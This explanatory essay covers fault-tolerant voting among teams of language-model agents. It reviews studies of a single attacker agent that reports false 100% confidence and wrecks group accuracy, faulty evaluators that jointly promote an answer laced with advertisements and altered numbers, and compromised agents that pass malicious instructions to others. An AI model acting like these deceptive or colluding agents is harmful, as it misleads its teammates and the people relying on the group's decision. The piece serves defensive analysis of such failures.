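After the update, the four workers read the same test log and vote on whether to keep the new version or roll it back. Each worker sends its vote in its own signed broadcast. The four broadcasts run at the same time under different run numbers and take 80 messages in total if no agent is faulty. Every honest agent gets the same list of votes, even if three of the five agents are faulty.

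The team still needs an honest majority to turn that list into a correct decision. If four voters split two to two, either pair could be the traitors, so no way of counting the votes is always right. Four voters can therefore tolerate only one traitor, although the broadcasts that carry their votes tolerate three. If the coordinator votes as well, the team can tolerate two.

If the team needs the right answer and not just agreement, it must count honest mistakes as faults too. A worker whose model misreads the log casts the same wrong vote as a traitor, so the majority is right only if mistaken workers and traitors together are a minority.

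*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats model errors as crash faults and argues that 2f + 1 agents can therefore tolerate f errors by majority vote, whereas malicious faults would require 3f + 1. The figure of 2f + 1 is correct, but model errors are not crash faults, because a crashed agent casts no vote and a mistaken one votes for the wrong answer. Majority voting works with 2f + 1 agents because the other f + 1 outvote the f mistaken ones. If broadcasts are signed and the network delivers messages on time, it works even when the f agents are malicious.

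A team can also choose a voting rule that guards against the worse error. If a faulty update would do far more harm than an unnecessary rollback, the team can keep the new version only when all four workers vote to keep it. One honest worker that finds a fault can then force a rollback, even if the other three are traitors. But a single traitor can also block every update, including good ones.

### Six faulty agents out of seven

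*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, CP-WBFT, works with six faulty agents out of seven (85.7%), which seems to break the honest-majority limit. In CP-WBFT, each agent gives an answer with a confidence score and switches to a neighbour's answer if its score is higher. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, even if only one agent supports it.

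One version uses the confidence given in each model's output, and the other uses a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues tested both on ten school maths problems and ten safety questions, chosen because a stronger model did well on them and a weaker one did badly.

The "faulty" agents were the weaker models, which tried to answer correctly and didn't falsify their confidence. In the first version, the faulty agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and the others on GPT-4o-mini. In the second, the faulty agents ran on Llama 3 and the others on Llama 3.1.

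In the first version, when all agents could talk to each other, the share of correct maths answers rose from 70% initially to 90% at the end. On the safety questions, it rose only from 25.7% to 30%. The initial maths figure means that 4.9 of the seven agents were right on average, so even if the honest agent was always right, the six faulty ones must have been right at least 65% of the time.

The classifier version did much better. On both sets of questions, only one of the seven agents was right at the start, and all seven were right at the end. But Zheng and colleagues had trained the classifiers on answers marked right or wrong. In separate tests, the classifiers identified correct answers about 85% of the time in maths and at least 93% on safety questions. The group could therefore recognise a correct answer without counting how many agents supported it.

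The honest-majority proof concerns traitors that behave exactly like honest parties with different inputs. Such a traitor would report the same high confidence as an honest agent, but none of the agents in this experiment was trying to do that. The experiment also can't test whether honest agents agree, because it had only one honest agent. Zheng and colleagues measured how many agents, honest or faulty, reached the right answer. When six of the agents could communicate only through a faulty agent at the centre, 28.6% of all agents reached it with the classifier version.

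### What one lying agent can do

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against agents that lie about their confidence. Most of the groups had four strong models, two weaker ones that followed the protocol, and one attacker that gave a weak model's answers with a confidence of 100%.

They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents ignore reported confidence and score each other's answers themselves. Each agent discards up to three answers that score lower than its own and uses the rest to revise its answer. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after six rounds, in tests where every agent could talk to every other.

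| Test | Strong model | Attackers | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| AIME 2025, a maths competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25, a maths competition | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

With CP-WBFT, a single attacker left every agent with a wrong answer to every AIME problem. SAC limited the damage, but it didn't always help the strongest agents. The four honest copies of GPT-5.6-sol solved all the HMMT problems alone, but only 93% after exchanging messages with the three attackers.

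Three attackers out of seven is more than the third that unsigned protocols can tolerate, but less than half. Lee and colleagues also require the network to meet a condition that keeps the number of faulty agents, F, below half. For any two separate groups of agents, some agent in one of the groups must have links to at least F + 1 agents outside its own group. If seven fully connected agents are split into groups of three and four, no agent has more than four such links, so F can be at most three.

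SAC doesn't guarantee that honest agents agree or that their answers are right. Under the network condition, any answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. That helps only if the agent can recognise good answers, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct ones. They also tested only one kind of attack. An attacker that wrote convincing but false solutions, or sent different answers to different agents, might do more damage.

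Scoring is also slow, because every agent calls its model twice in each round. Six rounds with seven agents take 91 model calls, including the first answers, whereas a signed broadcast needs no model calls once the sender has written its message.

### Signed answers and scores

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system closer to the team of five. Its agents sign their messages, the network delivers them on time, and a broadcast protocol prevents agents from sending different messages to different recipients. Workers write answers independently, and a separate group of evaluators scores each answer on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic.

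The evaluators broadcast their scores, so each can make the same calculation. They combine the scores for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the scores. A few extreme scores can't move it as far as they would move an average. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the system chose a correct answer 71% of the time. The workers used small open models, and the evaluators used stronger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Two simulated voting schemes that accept or reject one leader's answer scored 64% and 50%. Those results largely depended on the simulation's assumption that the leader's answer was about a third of the way or halfway down the ranking.

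Jo and Park then added faulty evaluators to eight honest ones on a single question. The faulty evaluators gave full marks to a faulty worker's answer, which contained advertisements and altered numbers, and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six faulty evaluators, but chose the faulty worker's answer with seven. Eight of the 15 evaluators were still honest at that point, so the system's fault tolerance did not exceed the honest-majority limit.

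The honest evaluators also made mistakes. On the same question, they and one faulty evaluator gave a wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one 55.6. A model's score is weaker evidence than a test that ordinary code can run, such as checking whether a repaired program gives the expected output. With such a test, the team needs only one honest worker with a working repair, however many others are faulty.

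### When honest agents give different answers

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents. Chu reasons that the classical protocols assume deterministic behaviour that others can verify, whereas a model's outputs vary, its reasoning is opaque, and it may go wrong gradually. Chu credits Jo and Park with a proof that such agents need new methods of verification, but their paper contains no such proof. Their system relies on the classical assumptions of signatures, timely delivery and an honest majority.

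*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that two agents with the same information and rules may reason differently and choose different actions, and both may be behaving correctly. An agent that differs from the others is therefore not necessarily faulty.

Agents can agree on one signed message without reasoning alike. In the team of five, ordinary deterministic code follows the protocol, and the models only supply inputs and act on the result. Consensus protocols allow honest parties to start with different inputs. They also make no assumptions about how faulty parties behave, so they cover an agent that goes wrong gradually.

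The objection is stronger when honest agents must produce identical results. In a replicated service such as MinBFT, a client waits for t + 1 matching replies. If a language model writes each reply, the honest replies may never match. Free-text votes have the same problem, since four honest workers may describe one fault in four ways and leave no majority. The workers can instead choose from fixed options, or one agent can write a text and the others vote to accept or reject it.

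Chu also objects that the number of faulty agents can grow during a run, because a compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others in its ordinary messages. Signatures don't prevent this, since the messages do come from the agent that signs them. The broadcast tolerates agents that become faulty partway through, as long as the total stays within t. The vote is more fragile, because two compromised workers out of four can force a tie.

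The broadcast could help malicious text spread, because it delivers the coordinator's exact words to every honest worker. The workers' code can reduce this risk by checking each message before a model reads it and accepting only instructions in a fixed format, such as a run number and a version number.
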